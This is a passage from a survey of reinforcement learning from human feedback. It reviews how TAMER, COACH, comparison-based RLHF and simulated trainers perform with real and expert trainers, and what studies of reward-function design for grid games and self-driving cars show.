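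Suppose the agent has three actions in some state, worth 1, 2 and 3. If it almost always takes the worst, its average is close to 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1. If it almost always takes the best, its average is close to 3, so the middle action has an advantage of about −1. The dog-training experiment with the "bad" and "good" dogs showed that human feedback changes sign in much the same way.

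If the agent chooses the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, its average is 1.15, so the middle action earns +0.85. If it chooses the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the average is 2.85 and the middle action earns −0.85. The table shows the effect of one update with α = 1 on a policy that stores a preference for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its preference.

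| Agent's policy | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the worst | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After praise for the middle action | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| Usually takes the best | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| After criticism of the middle action | 3% | 1% | 96% |

The trainer can therefore use the middle action as a stepping stone and discourage it later. Policy Shaping would count one "right" and one "wrong" for it and return to 50%. After ten "right" labels, the trainer would need to give ten "wrong" labels to get back to neutral.

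Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards over time, so they chose a model for TAMER that updates gradually and can follow the change. But praise that is weaker than TAMER predicts can undo earlier training. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it with a single press. Because this reward was much smaller than predicted, it lowered the prediction for staying still below the prediction for driving, and the robot drove forward. Stopping praise altogether would have done no harm, since TAMER doesn't update when the trainer is silent. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

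### What the convergence results require

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback is right on average. For each action, the average feedback must equal the return the agent can expect from taking that action and then following its current policy, minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. The advantage meets this condition. So would feedback of 1, 2 and 3 in the example, because on average the update depends only on how an action's feedback compares with that of the alternatives, not on where the trainer sets zero.

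The trainer also has to get the proportions right, which is difficult with only a "good" and a "bad" button. Suppose a robot can't tell smooth floors from rough ones and must choose one speed for both. Nine floors in ten are smooth, and driving fast gains 1 on each smooth floor and loses 20 on each rough one. Over ten floors, feedback proportional to those amounts adds up to 9 − 20 = −11, so the robot slows down. If the trainer presses "good" nine times and "bad" once, counted as +1 and −1, the total is +8 and the robot speeds up, even though every press had the correct sign.

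Besides knowing the correct move, the trainer needs to know what the agent will do next. A sacrifice in chess may be the best move for a strong player and a blunder for an agent that can't follow it up. Under the theorem's condition, the trainer should punish the sacrifice until the agent can play the continuation. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that giving exactly the right feedback would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice the trainer estimates its policy by watching.

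Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, wanted an algorithm that would work with any of three styles of trainer feedback: the immediate reward for a step, a label of 1 for correct actions and 0 for others, and the advantage. The original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns about 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, which means γ above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left whatever its value.

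Their version, E-COACH, discounts later feedback and credits each signal to every earlier action in the attempt. They prove that it converges under all three styles if the trainer applies her style consistently. The robot-arm study by Yu and colleagues found that people are not that consistent.

The proof for right-or-wrong labels is also limited because it sums the labels over an endless run. In a task that stops at the goal, E-COACH faces the old problem of positive circuits, where an agent can collect more reward by looping than by reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, walking straight to a goal four steps away returns about 3.9, while pacing back and forth forever returns about 50. E-COACH performed well in Shah and colleagues' simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, but a program gave the feedback. They note that people don't typically give immediate reward, the feedback style closest to standard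 reinforcement learning.

### Who gave the feedback

The TAMER experiments of 2009 come closest to testing the claim about non-experts. Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained the car. At least a quarter of each group could not program, and nobody was told how the algorithm worked. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game, while the earlier learning programs that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared five at most. After hundreds or thousands of games, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

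A recruitment email to AI students and postdocs offered a prize for the best Tetris agent and said that competitors from outside computer science "probably can't put up a fight". On the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as, or slightly better than, the fifteen with one. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

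These trainers also had some coaching. Between practice sessions, the experimenter read two pieces of advice to the Tetris trainers from outside computer science. One was to punish more often and praise less often until the agent did what they wanted, then reward that action heavily. The AI students and postdocs who trained the car first drove it themselves until they knew what good driving looked like. Their instructions also warned them not to reward an action before it happened, as many of Sophie's trainers had done with the empty bowls. The experiment therefore showed that people can train a TAMER agent after a short lesson in teaching it.

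*Deep TAMER* reports that its nine trainers gave about 1,000 signals each in 15 minutes, but it doesn't give their backgrounds. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. All nine trainers succeeded, which would make a true success rate below about 70% unlikely if they were a random sample of users. But they had practised with an experimenter on hand, which most users couldn't do.

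Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping with simulated feedback instead of human trainers. One of them labelled the best action in every state of two small games, and a program used those labels to give feedback with set rates of errors and silences. The algorithm received the true error rate as its value of $C$. Where a state had several equally good actions, they added a small penalty to all but one to preserve the assumption that each state has a single right action.

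Cederborg and colleagues then tried the algorithm with 26 volunteers from their campus. After playing Pac-Man for five minutes, the volunteers judged individual moves in recorded games. Agents trained with their labels did better than agents trained with labels from a program based on one winning strategy. On one board, agents averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without a teacher, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the volunteers'. On the other, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The program had marked down good moves that didn't belong to its strategy, whereas people could recognise several ways to win.

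This is good evidence that people can judge moves in a simple game, and it weakens the case for treating simulated trainers as an upper limit on human performance. But the volunteers never taught a learning agent, so they couldn't see whether their labels helped or change their approach if they didn't. Every agent would also have learned these boards from the game's own reward anyway.

The same experiment showed that the instructions given to trainers affected the results. Volunteers left 30% of moves unlabeled on average. Telling one group that silence would count as approval reduced the scores to 447 and 371, so on the second board their labels did no better than the program's. Yet treating silence as approval generally helped the agent, even when the trainers had been told that it meant disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally mean silence as approval. Another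 explanation they give is that the recorded moves were better than random, so approving of all of them was a fair guess.

The COACH demonstration used a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned to follow a ball, to approach the ball from afar but back away when close, to hide from it, to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and to drive to the cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer taught by combining simpler lessons. The trainer taught the robot to drive to the cylinder by first training it to follow the ball and then using the ball to lead it there, a technique borrowed from animal trainers.

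That trainer was one of the co-authors, which matters because of how the controls worked. The buttons were worth +1, −1 and +4. Each affected a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so one press could reinforce a sequence. For +1 and −1, the record faded over about 20 steps, or two thirds of a second. For +4, it faded over about 10,000 steps, or five and a half minutes, which is longer than the training of any one behaviour. Someone who took +4 to mean "very good" would have reinforced nearly everything the robot had done so far, including its mistakes.

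Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH for Minecraft, replaced the original's hand-made image features with a neural network that takes raw images. Agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Unlike the TurtleBot study, this one reports repeated runs, five for the block and three for the patrol. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped frequently and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned.

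Arumugam and colleagues departed from some of the theory to make the agent easier to train. In theory, the agent should choose its actions at random according to its policy, but trainers find such an agent hard to read, so theirs always takes the most probable action. They also keep the probabilities close together so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most probable. They argue that a trainer who sees no response to her feedback will become frustrated and give up. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the convergence result for COACH doesn't directly cover Deep COACH.

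Two of the paper's authors did all the training. They slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react, and did a warm-up run before each recorded one. They had also chosen the algorithm's settings after a long period of informal tuning. Although Arumugam and colleagues were interested in non-expert users, they acknowledge that their aim was "not to argue that most users would be successful", and they left that question to a future study.

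### What a demonstration by experts can show

A successful run by an author shows that a person can give suitable feedback in real time. This wasn't guaranteed, because the algorithm might have needed more signals, or more precise ones, than anyone could give. A failure would have suggested that other people would probably fail too, since even the agent's designers couldn't train it.

The two trainers' success is much weaker evidence that other users could train the agent. If only half of all users could do it, two people chosen at random would still both succeed a quarter of the time. These two were not chosen at random. They knew how the software used each press and what the agent could observe, so if something went wrong, they could distinguish a bad setting from bad teaching far more easily than an ordinary user could.

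The Deep COACH trainers also seem to have taught differently from novices. Early in the walk to the gold block, the vast majority of their signals were negative, whereas nearly all the Tetris and car trainers had given more praise than criticism. The difference could come from the tasks or the algorithms, since people may punish more when an agent visibly responds. But if it comes from the trainers, the Minecraft results depend on a teaching style that most people don't adopt unprompted and that Knox and Stone had to recommend to their trainers.

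Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, observe that many studies, including some of their own, use partly trained agents in place of human teachers, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to people. They cite an experiment on teaching robots by demonstration in which roboticists and non-roboticists behaved significantly differently, enough to affect how well some algorithms performed. In response, they released software for running studies with human teachers over the web, with hundreds of participants. GUIDE, a later system that learns from continuous feedback, had a larger group of trainers.

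Speed of learning may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) argues that simulated feedback can't reveal whether an algorithm frustrates its users. It describes an agent that takes spoken advice about what to do, and reports that this agent could outperform Policy Shaping in an experiment with people. Giving advice requires more knowledge than giving praise, because the trainer has to know which action to recommend. In a game simple enough for everyone to know that, giving advice may be easier than waiting for the agent to do something worth praising.

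## Training by comparison, with people and with simulated trainers

TAMER and COACH trainers had to watch the agent and respond in real time, which suits only tasks that an agent can learn in minutes. An agent that learns an Atari video game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made human feedback practical for such tasks by asking people to compare a small sample of short clips of the agent's behavior and using a reward model to score the rest.

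### The 2017 procedure

The method repeats three steps, which in practice run side by side:

1. The agent acts, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that she can't tell.
3. The software refits the reward model to the comparisons, and the agent goes on learning from the new version.

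The reward model scores each step of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two clips' total scores into the probability that the person picks the first clip. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the software discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is, so the model never gives any choice a probability above 95%. This limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points above another and a labeller picks the lower-scoring clip by accident. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. With the allowance for random answers, the penalty is about 3 instead of about 10.

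To save labels, the software fits three reward models to different samples of the comparisons and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. In some tasks this worked worse than asking about random pairs. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When all the labels came from the beginning, an agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A program had supplied those labels with no errors, but they covered only the play of an untrained agent, which gave little information about good play.

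### Who compared the clips, and what they were told

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the built-in reward functions hidden from the agent. People made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. At three to five seconds per comparison, this took between 30 minutes and five hours per task or game. At the US minimum wage, the comparisons for one game would cost about $36, and the computing about $25.

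Most of the labellers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, though one author labelled two of the robot tasks to save time. This is better evidence about non-experts than the COACH demonstrations provide. But the contractors didn't decide what the agent should learn. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and were told what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving a particular joint to the right. Moving left was worse than not moving at all, and the height of the joint broke ties. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

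Instructions like these are close to a reward function in words. In the Reacher task, a robot arm must keep its tip on a target. According to the instructions, being near the target for part of a clip and far away for the rest is worse than staying at a middle distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip on the target and half 2 units away, while another stays 1 unit away. If the penalty equals the distance, the arms tie, because the two halves add up to 0 + 2 for the first and 1 + 1 for the second. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the totals are 0 + 4 and 1 + 1, so the steady arm is better. Whoever wrote that instruction chose the shape of the penalty, as a programmer writing a reward function would have to.

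People also had to be able to judge the task from a video. The original robot tasks penalise large forces in the joints, which viewers can't see, so Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty.

In the most famous result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars. Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear how anyone would write reward functions for these behaviours, so these results are the best evidence that comparisons can teach what programmers can't specify. However, the researchers gave all the feedback themselves. Anyone can recognise a finished backflip, but the early comparisons are between different ways of falling over, and the trainer has to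 see which is closer to a flip. The contractors might have managed this too, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Where people did better or worse than a program

For each task, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward under the hidden reward function. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The human results came from single runs, while the others were averages of three or five, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

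Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other or worked at an uneven pace that concentrated the labels on a few stages of training. With human labels, the agent never cleared the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

People trained the agent better than the program did on two tasks. Contractors judging Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This helped the agent more than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward function, mainly thanks to whoever wrote the instructions. In Enduro, the agent scores by passing cars, which rarely happens when it acts at random. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could start learning sooner.

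Praise for progress alone can create a positive circuit, but the contractors also had instructions to count being passed as bad.

People can also be fooled in ways that a program can't. Labellers thought the robot hand had grasped a ball because the camera angle made it look that way, whereas a program that read the ball's position from the simulator would have marked the attempt as a failure. Adding a second camera would have helped more than finding a more skilful labeller.

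The method soon spread to language models, where a labeller compares two written answers to the same prompt. Researchers used it to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise texts and books (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *B-Pref*). ChatGPT followed, and comparison became the standard way to fit chatbots to people's preferences. Most of these systems treat a whole answer as a single action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that this largely removes the difference between judging by summed reward and judging by regret, a difference that matters a great deal for an agent that acts step by step.

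### Simulated trainers with artificial errors

Most tests of new algorithms for robots and games use simulated trainers. These trainers answer instantly and cost nothing, and the experimenter can measure exactly how well the agent did because she knows the reward function behind the answers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms with people other than themselves.

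Lee and colleagues thought that a program which never errs was an unrealistic substitute for a person. Their benchmark, B-Pref, therefore adds one artificial error at a time:

| Simulated trainer | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Picks at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
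| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Tie-calling | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The short-sighted trainer multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for each step that follows it in the clip, so an event 20 steps before the last step counts only 12% as much.

Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, a later algorithm that needs fewer comparisons, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-calling trainers but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, the skipping and tie-calling trainers produced better results than the perfect one. A likely reason is that a perfect trainer gives the same answer whether one clip is better by 0.01 or by 10, so the reward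 model learns to exaggerate trivial differences.

An error rate of 10% may be too low for people. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people with two buttons agreed with their own earlier answers 76.3% of the time. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 14%, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. This calculation doesn't count mistakes that a person makes both times.

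All six programs compute an answer from a reward function and then distort it, which treats the trainer's intention as a reward function. None of them can represent the courier robot's owner, who wants a limit on average breakages that no reward function can express. They also judge a clip by its total reward, as the learner assumes trainers do, although regret predicts people's choices better. Their standards never change, whereas people who trained virtual dogs punished a step that they would have praised in a dog that was performing worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed that these would shape a learning system, and the programs cannot reproduce this effect either.

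The same reward function then grades the finished agent. A high score shows that the algorithm can recover a reward function from a program's answers, which it must do to work with people whose goals have that form. It doesn't show that people's goals have that form or that people can convey them. A low score doesn't prove that the algorithm would fail with people, since agents learned Enduro better from people than from the perfect program.

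### Ratings from eight people

Kharyal and colleagues tested their algorithm, R4, with people as well as simulated trainers. The trainer puts each clip into a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", instead of comparing clips. The algorithm takes one clip from each class, ranks them by the reward model's predicted return, and compares the ranks with the classes. If the model ranks the good clip highest but puts the bad clip above the neutral one, two clips are each one place out, and the average squared error is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Training reduces this error. Only the order of the classes matters, so trainers can use as many as they like.

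Eight people rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both, using between 4 and 12 rating classes. The software used 100 ratings from each person for each task. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, while a simulated trainer would rate those clips alike. Even so, agents trained on the human ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ones, and clearly better than agents trained on the same human ratings with an earlier algorithm.

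Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings are noisy, the error is smallest if each clip's predicted rank equals its average rating. Random mistakes then tend to cancel out, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, but a misunderstanding that raters share, such as mistaking hovering for grasping, wouldn't.

"Nearly as well" is also a modest standard here. On Reacher, the agents trained on human ratings finished with an average return of −27.65, while the clips that people had rated averaged −13.27, so the agents appear to have ended up worse at the task than the typical clip. Measuring success by the task's own reward function is also a problem. Kharyal and colleagues see the differing ratings as a sign that people valued things the reward function leaves out. If so, an agent that learned those values accurately could score lower as a result.

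The study provides little evidence about non-experts. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or artificial intelligence, three of them in reinforcement learning. Participants also received a ranking of typical behaviours before they started. For Hopper, the ranking went from falling over immediately, to briefly trying to stand, to a single hop, to several hops in a row. As in 2017, people applied a standard that somebody else had written. They found the work easy, rating its workload at about 2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

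### Unreliable and hostile trainers

When several people give feedback, some may be careless and others may try to sabotage the agent. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each trainer $k$ a trust value, $\alpha_k$, which the software learns together with the reward model. If clip A's score exceeds clip B's by $\Delta$, trainer $k$ picks A with probability

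$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k \Delta}}$$

When two clips' scores differ by 1, a trainer with a trust value of 1 picks the better clip 73% of the time. A trainer with a value of 0 picks at random, so the software ignores her. A trainer with a value of −1 picks the better clip only 27% of the time, and the software learns from the opposite of her choices.

Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well if the saboteurs are honest and everyone else is lying. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity when inferring a single person's goal and errors. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by majority. Their software starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores all clips the same, so the larger group determines which way the scores first move.

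The software found the right direction in all 200 runs of a simple simulation with three reliable trainers and one hostile one, but never with one reliable trainer and three hostile ones. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of its four trainers always gave the wrong answer. PEBBLE, which gives all trainers' answers equal weight, almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. In most matched comparisons with little feedback, a consistently hostile trainer was even more useful than a random one, because the software could reverse the hostile trainer's answers.

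All these trainers were programs, and the hostile ones were programmed to favor the exact opposite of the true reward. Real people who disagree with the majority usually don't want the exact opposite of what it wants. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views. In the Pell Grant example, the majority outvotes the students who need the grant under ordinary pooling. A method that learned negative trust for those students would even count their choices as votes against the grant.

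*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* also estimates how reliable each trainer is, and one of its tasks is controlling blood glucose in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The feedback came from a previously trained agent. Few laypeople could tell from a glucose curve whether the insulin dose was right, so the agent's feedback reflects knowledge that a non-expert might lack.

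### Comments written in a user's style

A trainer could also explain her judgement in words. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that turning comments into numbers discards information. An answer that is correct but repetitive and one that is concise but full of typos might both score 0.8, although they need different corrections. They train a language model to produce an answer when given the comment that answer received. The user then asks for the kind of answer that would earn a favourable comment.

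Luo and colleagues tested whether the comments had to be professional. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write two comments on each answer to a mathematics problem, one in the style of an ordinary user and one in the style of a professional reviewer. The untrained model averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests. Training raised the average to 32.8% with the user-style comments and 35.3% with the reviewer-style comments. They conclude that user-style feedback is a practical source of training data because it is cheap and plentiful.

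The result shows that casual wording does limited harm, but it doesn't show that ordinary users' comments would work as well. The same model wrote both comments in a single response, so both styles reflected the same knowledge of mathematics. A real user may praise a wrong proof because it reads well. Luo and colleagues also selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage of training, which requires knowing the right answers.

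Even sensible comments had side effects. When the desired comments included praise for conciseness, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the later stage of training. A user who asks for short answers would not expect that this could make the model worse at mathematics.

### Teaching people to give the right kind of comparison

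The 2017 instructions told contractors to judge only events that they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This asks people to judge by summed reward, as the algorithm assumes, and to set aside their tendency to judge by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether such guidance works. All its participants first learned the rewards of a delivery game, in which a vehicle pays for each move, collects coins and tries to reach a destination. The experimenters then tried to shift people's choices towards one rule or the other:

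| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's total or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Small shift | No clear shift |

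The first intervention is impossible in practice because it requires the reward function that the software is meant to learn. The others are feasible, but the lessons in calculating regret didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship. People who took the lessons reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the experimenters suspect that the lessons had tired them out.

The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgement by summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgement by regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a third wording was meant to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead. Small changes in wording can therefore affect people's choices, but the effects are hard to predict.

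Training people to follow a rule also didn't guarantee a better reward model. People who learned to calculate summed reward followed that rule closely, but reward models fitted to their choices produced good policies less often than models fitted to untrained people's choices. The experimenters attribute this to the identifiability problem that affects comparisons of summed reward. In the spaceship game, untrained people followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the summed-reward rule. Changing the algorithm's assumption may make more sense than training people out of judging by regret, which conveys more about the goal.

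These interventions require some expertise, but how much depends on the intervention. To calculate regret, a trainer must know the best return available from each position, which takes a thorough understanding of the task and an idea close to the reinforcement-learning concept of value. A trainer needs no special knowledge to answer a reworded question, but the interface designer who words it must know what the algorithm assumes.

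The experiments also make the trainer's job easier than it would normally be. Every participant, including those who moved to the spaceship game, knew the exact rewards, so the results show how well people can apply a rule to a goal already expressed in numbers. A person with a new goal would have to work out what she wants while learning how to compare clips.

One proposal for future work is to collect some comparisons based on summed reward and others based on regret. Winning a lottery gives a higher summed reward than losing it, but buying the ticket was a mistake in terms of regret whether it won or lost. An algorithm could learn from both kinds of judgement if it were given the criterion each person used. If it confused the two, it could learn to buy lottery tickets.

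## Studies of experts writing reward functions

The case for non-expert trainers assumes, on weak evidence, that experts can write the reward functions that other people can't. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

### The Hungry Thirsty experiment

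Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design reward functions for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible, so the agent should eat until it gets thirsty, go to the water to drink, and then return to the food.

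A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. The task's own measure, which gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is, was already a correct reward function, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards meant to guide the agent along the way.

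Participants set four numbers to define a reward function that had to work wherever the food and water were. A function was valid if its best policy did as well at the task as the best policy under the task's own measure. Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) submitted a function that was valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did with food and water in opposite corners.

One participant, P25, chose these rewards:

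| Agent's state | P25's reward | Task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. As a ranking of moments this is sensible. But an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 at every step, forever. To do better, it has to walk $d$ steps to the food while hungry, eat for about ten steps until thirst strikes, and walk $d$ steps back while hungry and thirsty. If it never gets thirsty on the way out, its average reward per step is

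$$\frac{0.3d + 10 - d}{2d + 10}$$

When the food is 3 steps away, this is 7.9/16, or about 0.49, so the trip is worthwhile. When the food is 9 steps away, it is 3.7/28, or about 0.13, and the agent does better by staying at the water and never eating. The two strategies break even when the food is about 5.4 steps away. The real nine-step trip is even worse, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking that far without getting thirsty. Under the task's own measure, the nine-step trip averages 0.36 and endless drinking earns nothing.

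Most participants thought as P25 did. Booth and colleagues analysed what people said as they worked, and found that 83% considered how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Novices who train agents with praise are short-sighted in the same way. Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

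Participants counted as experts if they had passed one class that covered reinforcement learning in depth. The 30 participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. They worked on one task for one hour, and engineers with years of practice might do better. No novices wrote reward functions for comparison, so the experiment can't show that training makes no difference. It does show that people who have studied reinforcement learning often can't write a reward function for a toy problem, even when they have been told how success will be measured.

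### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Trial and error can also lead to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward function until her agent learns well may end up with one that works only for that agent's algorithm and settings.

To test how much the learning algorithm and its settings matter, the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how well the agents then did at the task. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.07 between agents with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and agents with a γ of 0.8. Some disagreement is expected here, since changing γ can change which policy is best. But tau was only 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which only controls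 how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates. Rankings of 107 functions that participants had written also agreed poorly from one algorithm to another.

In the study with people, 22 participants tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, P20 discarded a function that led a common neural-network version of Q-learning to keep the agent fed for about 28 steps per game. With the function P20 submitted, the same algorithm kept the agent fed for only 0.2 steps per game.

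This finding is weaker than the one about invalid functions. "Much better" meant an average of only four more steps per game out of 200, and a difference that size with one algorithm was enough to count. Participants were also competing to train the best agent with an algorithm they chose, so it made sense for them to tune the reward to it. This tuning causes harm when someone reuses the function with another algorithm or tries to compare two algorithms fairly with it. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two functions, one to define the problem and another to help the agent learn.

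### Reward functions for autonomous driving

Published research gives a better idea of what professionals produce. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten of the reward functions in detail, usually after writing to the researchers, and developed eight checks, most of which don't require a trained agent. Five of the checks look for definite flaws:

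| Flaw | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a method instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Ranking two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 functions gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | All 9 functions |
| A loophole the agent can learn | No catastrophic ones, but one car always kept to the middle of the track |
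| Leaving out something that matters | All 10 functions, by the reviewers' own judgement |

The other three are warning signs: counting the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and describing the problem incompletely. All eight teams that explained their design process used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

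For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. A function that rewards progress and penalizes the collision too lightly gives the car that crashes the higher return. Nobody who wrote these functions wanted that result, and they could have found it by calculating the two returns.

The check on risk asks how often a car may crash before the function makes staying parked the better option. Suppose a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If a fraction $p$ of trips are safe, driving and parking are equally good when

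$$10p - 50(1 - p) = 0$$

so $p$ = 5/6. The designer has accepted one crash for every five safe trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is a crash every 55 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash, she would have to set the crash's return at about −1,000,000. Few people would guess that number by asking themselves how bad a crash feels next to a successful trip.

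A car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test in this way. The crash rate for the drunk drivers is the researchers' rough estimate.

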